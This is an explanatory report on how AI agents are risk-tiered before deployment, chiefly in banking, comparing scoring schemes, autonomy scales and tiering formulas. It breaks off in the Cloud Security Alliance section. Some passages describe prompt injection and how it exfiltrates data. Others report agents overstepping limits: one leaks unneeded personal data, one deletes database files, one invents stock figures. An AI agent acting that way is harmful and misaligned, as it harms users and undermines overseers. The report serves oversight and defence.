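# Risk tiering of AI agents before deployment: how scores and trust levels are set, and whether they predict incidents

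## What is risk tiering of an AI agent, and what is it for?

Risk tiering means grading an AI agent by the harm it could do, before it starts work on live systems. Assessors answer a fixed set of questions about the agent, combine the answers into a score, and use the score to place the agent in a band such as low, medium or high. The band determines which safeguards apply, who must sign off, and often how much the agent may do on its own. Banks have long sorted their statistical models in a similar way, and much of the vocabulary comes from banking.

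An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. If a customer asks about a bank fee, a chatbot only replies, while an agent can open the customer's account, find the fee, refund it and write to the customer. An agent can therefore move money by mistake, whereas somebody would have to believe a chatbot's wrong reply and act on it before any money moved.

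When a bank registers an ordinary statistical model, reviewers know its inputs, calculation and outputs. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives four reasons why agents are not fixed in this way. An agent may take different steps in response to identical instructions, because the language model samples at random at every stage of its reasoning. It chooses its tools while it runs. It may hand work to other agents whose state its owner does not control. And an outside company can change the underlying language model at any time, so the agent in use may differ slightly from the one the bank approved. Random sampling and vendor updates also make chatbots harder to review. The larger difference is that an agent can change a database, place a trade or message a customer before anyone has checked the action.

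Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, made a similar point in June 2024. He compared AI with electronic trading, where machines first supplied information to traders, then assisted them, and finally traded on their behalf. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he said that the consequences of weak controls "increase steeply" along that path and that banks should have controls and clear accountability in place before each step.

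### From intake form to approval

Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer questions about accounts and refund mistaken fees. The team behind the agent first fills in an intake form covering the agent's purpose and owner, the data it reads, the systems it can change, and the points at which it must stop and ask a person. Vague answers weaken every later step. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state such boundaries "in terms that can be tested". "Refunds up to $50 without approval" is testable in a way that "helps customers with fees" is not.

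Assessors next grade the agent separately on each risk dimension, such as the sensitivity of the data or how easily staff could reverse a refund. A formula combines the grades into a risk score, and cut-off points divide the range of scores into risk tiers. In principle, the score measures inherent risk, which is the harm the agent could do and how likely that harm is, before accounting for safeguards. In practice, the score can also reflect safeguards. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives an agent a lower grade for autonomy when a person must approve its every action, although human approval is itself a safeguard.

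An agent's tier determines its controls, which are the safeguards that the organisation applies to it, such as human approval, limited permissions, logging or a stop switch. Liu and colleagues assign documentation and audit logs to their lowest tier, a kill switch and closer monitoring to the middle tier, and validation by an outside party, and possibly board approval, to the highest. The risk that remains once the controls are in place is called residual risk. Whoever decides on approval accepts this risk, refuses it, or sends the agent back with narrower permissions.

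An agent's approval does not last indefinitely, because a new tool, a new source of data or a move from internal to public use can make the old score wrong. Liu and colleagues concede that their framework assesses risk only at one point in time, and they tell users to run it again after any significant change. Narayanan and Nagaraj would automate much of this work. In their design, a program scans agents' configuration files whenever someone edits them, a second stage runs tests suited to the tier, and an agent cannot run unless the bank's inventory lists it as validated.

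### Risk tier, trust level and autonomy level

A risk tier expresses how bad an AI agent's failure could be. A trust level grades what the agent may do without a person's approval. Some schemes call this a "trust tier", so "high tier" can mean either high risk or high trust. An autonomy level grades how far the agent acts without human direction, whether or not it has earned that freedom. For example, an agent switched on with full permissions and no review has a high autonomy level but no trust level.

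An agent's level of risk often doesn't match how freely it can act. Liu and colleagues put their example of a decision-support agent, which only advises a person, in the highest of their three tiers because such agents may read regulated clinical or financial data. An agent that sorts public news stories overnight with nobody watching would have a great deal of freedom but little at stake. An agent in the top risk tier can also still have permission to run. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's system, a high tier alone never blocks an agent, but a failed test blocks both the agent and every agent that depends on it. In their simulation of 17 agents, one top-tier agent failed, which also blocked six dependent agents. The three other top-tier agents at the head of their own chains of dependent agents stayed in service.

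Schemes also number their tiers in opposite directions, so a reader can't tell whether "a Tier 1 agent" is low or high risk without knowing which scheme was used. Tier 1 is the lowest risk for Liu and colleagues and the highest for Narayanan and Nagaraj. The OCC also reserves Tier 1 for the most critical uses, according to the law firm Jones Day in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

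### Where the practice comes from

The closest predecessor of risk tiering for AI agents is model risk management in banking, where a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit scorecard. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, which called for more extensive and rigorous treatment where a model's failure would be particularly harmful to the bank. The regulators asked banks to set priorities for validation, meaning the independent checking of models, and to keep an inventory of every model with the names of the people responsible. They did not prescribe tiers, but sorting models into tiers became the usual way for banks to follow the guidance, and Narayanan and Nagaraj treat a risk tier for every model in the inventory as part of mature practice.

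On 17 April 2026 the two regulators, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). It sorts models by "materiality", which combines a model's exposure (how much business depends on its output, for instance the size of a loan portfolio) with its purpose. A bank may do little more for an immaterial model than list it and watch for changes, while a material one warrants comprehensive oversight. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They use "inherent risk" more narrowly than most agent schemes do, to mean weaknesses in the model itself, such as complexity, shaky assumptions and poor data.

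A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says that a bank's wider risk management should determine what controls such systems need. Liu and colleagues mistakenly attribute this exclusion to the 2011 guidance, which predates the technology and does not exclude such systems. In a companion bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

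By October 2026, supervisors were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, and how they would shut one down, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", with four illustrative risk tiers. The tiers depend on consequences and autonomy. In an OCC example quoted by Mayer Brown, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or assign controls to tiers, and it tells examiners that banks need not use the framework to assess themselves, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework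 for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026).

Risk tiering also draws on two other traditions. Since the mid-2000s, software security teams have scored vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 to help decide which to repair first, and agent schemes borrow the method of combining several graded features into one number. The idea of levels comes from engineers who study automation. Liu and colleagues trace it from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, through the familiar levels of driving automation, to a recent five-level scale for AI agents by Feng and colleagues. The agent scale names each level after the user's role, from operator, who directs everything, to observer, who can only watch. An autonomy level cannot stand in for a risk tier, because it describes who is in charge but not what is at stake.

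### The argument against treating all agents alike

Advocates of tiering argue mainly that applying the same controls to every agent fails. In May 2026, Shiva Varma, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), said that companies treat an agent as either locked down or fully trusted, and that uniform controls then cause two problems. If the controls are strict enough for an agent that makes payments, they are excessive for one that summarises documents, so delivery slows and staff start building agents without the reviewers' knowledge. Lighter controls that suit the summariser leave the payment agent with too little supervision. Channel Dive reported Varma as saying that many organisations have no agent governance or only a blanket policy, and that teams discover in production that a tool can do things it should not.

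Gartner's remedy is to sort agents into four levels of autonomy. Level 1 agents only read information and report to the user who asked. Level 2 agents draft and recommend, and people carry out the actions. Level 3 agents act after a person approves each action. Level 4 agents act alone within set limits, while people review exceptions and logs. Each level adds controls, from scoped data access and usage logs at level 1 to continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and automatic circuit breakers at level 4.

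The reasoning about over- and under-restriction is plausible, but it supports grading in general and does not show that Gartner's grades are the right ones. Liu and colleagues place a decision-support agent in their top tier, with outside validation. The same agent would be on Gartner's second level, where the recommended additions are tests of output quality and training for users. The two schemes would require very different amounts of effort for the same software because Liu and colleagues' tier depends on the data, while Gartner's level depends on the agent's freedom to act.

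Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they find only after incidents in production. Its announcement describes no survey or model behind the forecast, and the firm sells advice on the subject. The forecast combines decommissioning, which means giving up on an agent, with demotion, which means reducing its freedom after bad experience. Demotion is roughly what a working system of trust levels should do. Channel Dive left it out and reported that 40% of companies will decommission agents.

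### Three purposes

Tiering serves at least three purposes, though people who defend it tend to speak as if it had a single benefit. Evidence that it serves one purpose is not evidence that it serves the others.

Much of Gartner's argument is about how to allocate limited review effort. Suppose a team has 400 hours to review 100 agents. Under uniform rules, each agent gets four hours. If the team puts ten agents in a top tier and spends two hours on each of the rest, it has 22 hours for each of the ten. That is enough for serious testing, such as attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. Narayanan and Nagaraj separate the tiers further, requiring adversarial tests and at least 500 samples of an agent's reasoning for the top tier, and only a check on outputs for the lowest. For allocating review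 effort, the scores only need to rank agents sensibly, even if the failure rates they imply are badly wrong.

The claim that tiers predict incidents is a stronger one. It means that agents in higher tiers will later have more incidents, or worse ones. An incident is an event in which an agent's action or failure caused harm or came close to it. A scheme's predictive validity is how well its earlier scores match later incidents. This is hard to observe, partly because the tiers affect which incidents occur. If the riskiest agents get the strictest controls and the controls work, those agents may have few incidents, which will make a sound score look inaccurate.

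Bank regulators' settled view is that forecasts should be checked against outcomes. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies recommend this particularly for models that rely substantially on expert judgement, and risk scores for agents rely on little else. Under the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC, such a score would arguably have counted as a model, because the definition included methods that turn expert judgement into a number. A bank would then have had reason to validate it. The 2026 definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it probably excludes a formula that averages a dozen grades in a spreadsheet.

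The remaining purpose of tiering is to record who decided what. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the head of the business line to set an agent's impact score and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it. They count a failure of the record as a risk in itself, because a bank that does not know what its agents connect to cannot truthfully attest that it governs them, even if the agents behave well. The record keeps much of its value even if the score does not predict incidents, because an investigator can still use it after an incident to find out what the approver knew and accepted. But a signature does not make the score correct. If a second assessor would have put the same agent in a different tier, the score reflects one person's opinion, and the agent's controls depended on who filled in the form.

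## Which features of an agent are scored?

Published schemes score much the same features of an agent but count and group them differently. Liu and colleagues grade twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses four broad factors and mainly addresses software bought from vendors. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026, updated in May), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is.

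In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) score an agent's individual risks rather than the agent as a whole. Assessors list the agent's components, design and capabilities, look up the risks attached to each in a register, and grade every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Two of the three work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Their framework and Liu and colleagues' are different schemes, though both are abbreviated ARC.

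The features fall under three heads: security, behaviour specific to AI agents, and impact.

### Security

An agent's permissions limit what a mistake or an attack can do directly. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a low grade to an agent with narrow, read-only access to non-sensitive data, and a high grade to one that can write to live systems, impersonate users or handle encryption keys. An agent can also have wider permissions than the person using it, who may then get information through it that they could not open themselves. In one of IMDA's case studies, testers checked an internal agent at the property company City Developments for this problem. They logged in with accounts restricted to one part of the business and asked indirectly for information about other parts, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue.

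System reach is which systems an agent can access. Liu and colleagues grade a single internal system as 1, several internal systems as 2, and third-party or cross-domain systems as 3. These systems are hard to list for a "computer use" agent, which uses a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, because it can do almost anything its user could do in a browser, regardless of which tools are listed for it.

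Exposure to untrusted content matters because an attacker can plant instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models do not reliably separate their instructions from other text they read, and that reading emails and web pages is part of an agent's normal work. To steal data this way, an attacker needs a place to plant the text, an agent with access to something valuable, and a way to get the data out. An agent that reads customers' emails, opens their accounts and sends replies provides all three.

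Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible. When it built its first agent for outsiders, it judged the risk higher because strangers could try to manipulate the agent. It therefore gave the agent specially selected data and had staff vet each message before the agent read it.

Data can also leak without an attacker. Google and three Singapore agencies tested a computer-use agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. The reasons in its logs were sometimes that the details were relevant and sometimes that it had to use everything it had been given. Liu and colleagues include a dimension for data egress, meaning the routes by which data can get out. It would record that such an agent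 sends information to an outside system, but not that the agent tends to send too much.

### Behaviour specific to AI agents

The more autonomy an agent has, the more steps it can take before anyone notices a mistake. IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in how likely errors are, because an agent that follows a written procedure has fewer decisions to get wrong than one told to use its judgement. Chained actions make an early mistake worse. For example, if a supply-chain agent invents a stock figure, later steps may order far too much or too little. Liu and colleagues call this dimension "temporal coupling" and give the top grade to agents that run in continuous feedback loops.

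Memory lets an error or an attack outlast the session in which it began. It can also expose one person's information to another, as in Syed and colleagues' example of an agent that recalls a previous user's health data in a new session. Liu and colleagues grade persistence (how long the agent remembers) separately from aggregation risk (the harm that can arise when an agent accumulates or combines information).

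An agent that directs other agents can pass its errors on to them. Groups of agents can also fail even when each member works as designed. In an example from IMDA, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks those refunds. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the conflict.

Unpredictability is the hardest of these features to grade from a form, and none of the four schemes grades it by measurement. IMDA uses the complexity of the task and of the system as stand-ins. Unpredictability can be measured, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics covering consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety. Its tests of 15 models on two benchmarks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains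 in reliability. Those results date from February 2026 and do not cover the newest models, but they suggest that an assessor should not lower an agent's grade merely because it has moved to a more capable model.

### Impact

Data sensitivity determines how much harm a disclosure would cause, and reversibility is how much of an error staff can undo. Staff can easily move a meeting booked for the wrong day, but an email to a customer is hard to take back. A wrongly placed order may create a contract that remains in force after staff correct the database entry.

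Blast radius is how many people, records or systems one failure could affect. The Cloud Security Alliance calls it "impact radius" and asks assessors to estimate the greatest plausible harm from a single adverse event. They consider the data that could leak or be corrupted, the systems that could stop, the bad decisions the agent could make at scale, and the false information it could spread to shared records or other agents.

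An agent can do harm by stopping, so the importance of the process is a separate consideration. The Alliance's criticality factor covers what would break if the service were unavailable, wrong or hostile, and the grade rises if no realistic substitute exists. Liu and colleagues have no equivalent dimension; the closest is "decision scope", which ranges from decisions about one task to decisions for the whole enterprise.

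One agent may do both trivial and dangerous work, so Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT support ticket instead of the agent as a whole. It asked how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

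### What the four schemes ask

| Feature | Liu and colleagues | Cloud Security Alliance | IMDA | Khoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | | | | |
| Permissions | Action authority | Access permissions | Scope of actions | Access controls; capabilities such as payments |
| System reach | System reach | Part of access permissions | Access to external systems (impact) | Capabilities such as computer use |
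| Untrusted content | No dimension | No separate factor | Access to external systems (likelihood) | Prompt-injection risks in the register |
| Routes for data to leave | Data egress paths | Part of impact radius | Access to external systems (impact) | Data breaches, as a type of harm |
| **AI-specific** | | | | |
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy | Level of autonomy | No separate grade |
| Memory | Persistence; aggregation risk | Raises the autonomy grade | Raises the data-sensitivity risk | Memory, as a component |
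| Chained or unpredictable actions | Temporal coupling | Part of autonomy | Task complexity; system complexity | Planning capability; agent failure |
| Control over other agents | Control authority | Part of autonomy | Part of system complexity | Delegation capability; system architecture |
| **Impact** | | | | |
| Data sensitivity | Data sensitivity | Part of permissions and impact radius | Access to sensitive data | Data sensitivity |
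| Reversibility | Reversibility | Part of impact radius | Reversibility | Not a listed criterion |
| Blast radius | Blast radius; decision scope | Impact radius | Number of processes supported | Part of the impact grade |
| Importance of the process | No separate dimension | System criticality | Domain and use case | Domain; use case; system criticality |
| **Test results for the agent itself** | No | No | Separate, later stage | No |

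IMDA's tenth factor, which has no row in the table, is whether an outside party supplies or operates the agent. If one does, the organisation may be unable to see how the agent works or what it does with data.

The schemes borrow from common sources, so the overlap between their four lists is weaker evidence about what causes incidents than four independent findings would be. Liu and colleagues drew their dimensions from existing frameworks and discuss the Cloud Security Alliance's framework as related work. IMDA bases its account of an agent's components partly on GovTech's framework. The overlap does show what practitioners currently worry about.

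An agent can get a strange score even on a well-chosen dimension. Liu and colleagues give an agent a 1 for action authority if it only reads or advises, and a 3 if it has full authority to execute transactions. Yet the transaction agent in their worked example gets a 1, although they describe this type of agent as executing purchases and payments. It also gets a 1 for reversibility, which means that staff can fully undo its actions. A 3 on either dimension would have moved it from the middle tier to the top one.

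### Five levels of autonomy

Nearly every scheme includes autonomy, and Liu and colleagues include it twice, as a dimension and through the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It illustrates the levels with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same, and a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

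- **Level 1, user as operator.** The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and helps to complete code.
- **Level 2, user as collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Level 3, user as consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
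- **Level 4, user as approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- **Level 5, user as observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since only the user's role changes between their levels. Developers can require a highly capable agent to ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. Other scales mix autonomy with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of definitions and metrics, includes a scale that runs from performing a single automated task to performing all tasks without oversight, so a system can move up it partly by becoming more versatile.

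Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, draws the same distinction, but its four "scopes" raise agency and autonomy together. In its running example, an agent in scope 1 finds free times in people's calendars. In scope 2 it proposes a meeting and sends the invitations once the user approves, and in scope 3 it books the meeting without asking. In scope 4 it reads in one meeting's notes that people agreed to hold another, and books it unprompted. AWS acknowledges that an agent may have wide powers but need approval for every action, yet no scope combines high agency with low autonomy.

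An agent's autonomy is partly a design choice, but some designs also rely on the model's judgement. A level 4 agent must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. Developers can partly avoid this problem by building approval rules into the software around the model, so that a payment tool, for instance, will not run unless a person approves it. IMDA recommends such limits over written instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions.

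The software can also set different rules for different actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, can read files without approval by default, but it needs approval to edit them or to run system commands. Approval for edits lasts for one session, and approval for commands can last for the whole project. A single rating such as "Level 4" would be a rough average of these rules.

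Feng and colleagues propose checking an agent's autonomy level with tests in which a user is available to help. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. Testers then increase the user's involvement each round until the agent reaches a chosen pass rate, and the help needed at that point determines the level. The level therefore depends partly on the agent's capability. A poor agent that never asks for help would fail the early rounds and receive a low autonomy level, although in real use it would run unsupervised and make many mistakes.

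### Severity without likelihood

Most of the scored features concern how bad a failure would be rather than how likely it is. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately asks for the worst case if the system errs or someone misuses it, reasoning that threats change while the possible consequences stay the same. Syed and colleagues likewise base their four tiers on the consequences of failure, from easily checked errors to irreversible harm. They also rate the severity of particular failures, but say these ratings are their own illustrations and nobody has validated them against data.

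Severity cannot distinguish a reliable agent from an unreliable one. Suppose two agents each handle 10,000 refund requests a month and can pay up to $50 per request. One wrongly pays 1 request in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000, so the first could lose $5,000 a month and the second $50. If they have the same permissions, data and memory, they would get the same grade on all twelve of Liu and colleagues' dimensions. Severity is still a reasonable place to start, because an organisation usually knows what data an agent can read long before it knows how often the agent fails.

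IMDA's likelihood factors describe the agent's circumstances: its autonomy, the complexity of its task and system, its contact with external systems, and who operates it. These factors could plausibly cause failures, but they don't measure failure itself, so the two refund agents would still look identical.

Khoo and colleagues come closest to a direct estimate. One of their worked examples is a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports. Of the 38 risks that apply to it, 10 are serious and likely enough to require controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 out of 5 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because researchers have shown such attacks in several real cases and an attacker needs no access to the system. The other example is an agent that builds web apps for people who cannot code. The risk that it deletes database files scores 4 for likelihood,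 partly because a similar product, Replit, had done so. Because this evidence is about agents of the same kind, it cannot establish whether the agent under review resists attack better than its rivals.

Tests of the actual agent could fill the gap. Syed and colleagues describe a benchmark in which Zhan and colleagues tested 30 agents with 1,054 prompt-injection cases. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. A current figure for the agent under review would be a better indication of how likely it is to fail than a grade for "access to external systems". However, Liu and colleagues' framework names prompt injection only in a supplementary checklist for coding assistants, outside the twelve dimensions.

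One reason for the omission is that organisations often use the tier to decide how much testing an agent needs, as in Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, so the tier has to come first. IMDA also places testing after the risk assessment, though it tells organisations to reassess if they find anomalies later. Scoring the agent again after testing would solve this, but for bought agents, test results may not exist or may not be public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in its safety section.

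### What assessors can know before deployment

Before an agent starts work, assessors can use documents and settings to establish features such as its permissions, the systems it connects to, the classification of its data, whether it keeps memory between sessions, and whether staff can reverse its actions. Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare these facts on a simple form and that a central team checks them. The answers can still be wrong, but a reviewer can compare them with the agent's configuration.

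Tests can estimate how often an agent makes errors, how consistent it is and how well it resists attack. Their main limitation is that they can miss rare failures. If an agent passes 500 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 60 failures in 10,000 runs. The estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble real work, which is difficult to arrange for an agent that will meet attackers, unusual customers and other companies' systems.

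Other features, including the agent's real level of autonomy, depend on how people use it. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, an agent that officially needs approval is in practice acting alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent, though most of these are probably for safe, routine commands. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, a grade that depends on human approval will become less accurate over time, even if nobody changes the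 agent.

Organisations can measure part of this once the agent is running. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends inserting proposals with serious errors to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. This test helps distinguish careless reviewers from a good agent, since either could produce a low rejection rate.

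An organisation can restrict how an agent is used when that use is hard to predict. GovTech introduced two coding agents in October 2025 for its own employees only, on lower-risk systems and with no connections to external tool servers. The second phase extends access to developers in other agencies and later to outside contractors, and gradually adds approved connections. Each extension changes the answers to the questions about system reach and exposure to untrusted content.

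## How do the answers become a score and a tier?

Published formulas differ in how they turn an agent's grades into a score and a tier. One uses the highest grade, one averages the grades, one multiplies them, and one combines a product with a sum, so the same agent can be in the top tier under one formula and the lowest under another.

A hypothetical refund agent at an online shop shows how. The agent reads customers' emails, their orders and the shop's refund policy, and it pays refunds without asking anyone. Staff see only the cases it passes on to them, but they can step in or switch it off. Its grades are hypothetical too: none of the schemes' authors scored this agent, and another assessor could reasonably choose differently. On the twelve dimensions of Liu and colleagues, each graded from 1 to 3, it might look like this:

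| Dimension | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | Acts alone, but staff can intervene |
| Decision scope | 1 | Decides one refund at a time |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | One refund does not lead to another |
| Action authority | 3 | Pays out money |
| System reach | 2 | Uses several internal systems |
| Blast radius | 2 | Could exhaust one department's refund budget |
| Persistence | 1 | Keeps no memory between emails |
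| Reversibility | 3 | The shop cannot readily recover a payment |
| Control authority | 1 | Directs no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | Reads confidential customer records |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | Handles each email separately |
| Data egress paths | 2 | Sends payments and notices by controlled routes |

The grades add up to 21, an average of 1.75.

### When the highest grade decides

Liu and colleagues assign tiers by these rules:

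- An agent is low risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- It is medium risk if its highest grade is 2, or if the average is 1.5 or more.
- It is high risk if any dimension scores 3, or if the agent is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, where the user only observes.

The refund agent is high risk because it scored 3 for both action authority and reversibility. Under this critical-dimension rule, one high grade puts an agent in the top tier, whatever its average. A system of several agents gets the highest tier of any agent in it.

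The average never changes the tier, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one grade of 2 or 3, and any such grade already takes the agent out of the low tier. Liu and colleagues' example of a coding assistant averages only 1.17 but is medium risk because it has two 2s, although they write that averaging helps to separate low from medium risk. There is also no borderline between low and medium, since an agent either has a grade above 1 or does not, yet they say that autonomy levels 3 and 4 lift an agent on that borderline.

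Very few agents can qualify as low risk under this rule. Twelve dimensions with three grades each allow 531,441 combinations, of which one is low risk, 4,095 are medium and the remaining 99% are high. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations. Of the seven illustrative agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept is medium risk, and remembering the current session would be enough to make it medium.

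Liu and colleagues accept that their rule may discourage products that are risky but valuable. They give the example of ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they credit with drastically improving clinical efficiency. They defend the rule on the grounds that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They also argue that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products that disregard governance will not survive once legislation becomes binding.

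That reply is right about some pairs of dimensions. The refund agent's lack of memory, for example, doesn't make a wrong payment recoverable. But some low grades do offset high ones. Authority to make payments is less dangerous if a person must approve each payment, and an agent with few ways to send data out is less likely to leak regulated data. The argument about early warning also supports flagging a high grade more than it supports moving the whole agent to the top tier, since a flag would warn the developers just as early.

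A crowded top tier also defeats one purpose of tiering, which is to concentrate review effort. In the earlier example of 400 review hours for 100 agents, each of the ten top-tier agents got 22 hours. If four in seven agents were in the top tier, as in Liu and colleagues' illustrations, each top-tier agent would get about five and a half.

The rule also ignores the cumulative risk from many medium problems. An agent with a 2 on all twelve dimensions is medium risk, while an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s is high risk. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, an unsigned web page on measuring AI risk, identifies this as the general weakness of taking a maximum. The refund agent has two 3s, so it would stay in the top tier even if its developers reduced its other ten grades to 1. To move it to a lower tier, they would have to reduce both 3s, perhaps by having the agent prepare refunds for another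 system to pay and by holding each payment for a day so that staff could cancel it.

### Averages can hide a high grade

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, use a weighted average. Their framework scores single actions, such as submitting a form, and not whole agents. A language model or a person grades the action from 0 to 1 on each dimension, and can do so separately for different contexts, such as a trusted and an untrusted website. The raw score is:

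γ = Σ u × (Σ p × s)

Here s is the grade for one dimension in one context, p is that context's share of the dimension (the shares add up to 1), and u is the dimension's weight. The inner sum runs over contexts and the outer sum over dimensions. Dividing by U, the total of the weights, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100:

normalised γ = 100 × γ ÷ U

The sample cut-offs are 30 and 60. The system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards suited to the case to those that score from 30 up to 60, and escalates those that score 60 or more to a person. Elsewhere in the paper, the system blocks actions that score 60 or more, so a customer's refund would be blocked instead of going to a person.

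The refund agent can be scored this way by treating "pay a refund" as the action and reusing the twelve grades above. When grades of 1, 2 and 3 are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, the twelve add up to 4.5. With equal weights and a single context, the score is 100 × 4.5 ÷ 12 = 37.5, which is medium.

Averaging lets a low grade on one dimension offset a high grade on another. For example, if an action had the maximum grade on authority to pay, irreversibility and blast radius, and the minimum on the other nine dimensions, it would score 25, and the system would approve it automatically.

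Satta Chiris and Mishra recognise the problem and add a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread, the weighted variance:

σ² = (1 ÷ U) × Σ w × (s − γ ÷ U)²

Here w is the joint weight of a dimension and a context, and γ ÷ U is the average grade. The square root of the variance, multiplied by 200, gives a concentration figure between 0 and 100. For the refund action, the variance is 0.13 and the concentration is 72, so a few dimensions account for much of the score. For the action with three maximum grades, the concentration is 87.

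Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review when the average is low and the variance is high. But they give no cut-off for high variance, and their sample table of decisions uses only the average. An organisation that copied the table without adding its own rule for variance would get little protection from calculating it.

Averages also depend on the length of the questionnaire. If someone adds four dimensions that have no bearing on refunds, and the action scores 0 on each, the total is still 4.5 but is now divided by 16. The score falls to 28.1 and the refund goes through automatically, even though the agent hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving out dimensions that don't apply to a type of agent, though in their scheme the average has no effect anyway.

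Weights can push the score the other way. If action authority and reversibility each counted five times as much as any other dimension, the original twelve grades would give 62.5, which is high. Satta Chiris and Mishra let users set the weights and suggest, for example, 50% for core dimensions that apply everywhere, 40% for those specific to an industry and 10% for those specific to the action.

Scoring actions has a clear advantage over scoring agents because the score can depend on the circumstances. A refund to a long-standing customer could score differently from one to an account opened yesterday. In *AURA*'s case study, an agent is about to submit personal data to sign up for an account on an untrusted website. The action scores 58, with the highest grades for consent and autonomy, so the agent must first confirm the email address with the user and verify the user's identity. A score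 of 60 would have required the agent to escalate the decision to a person.

### Products treat ranks as quantities

The Cloud Security Alliance multiplies four factors:

system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

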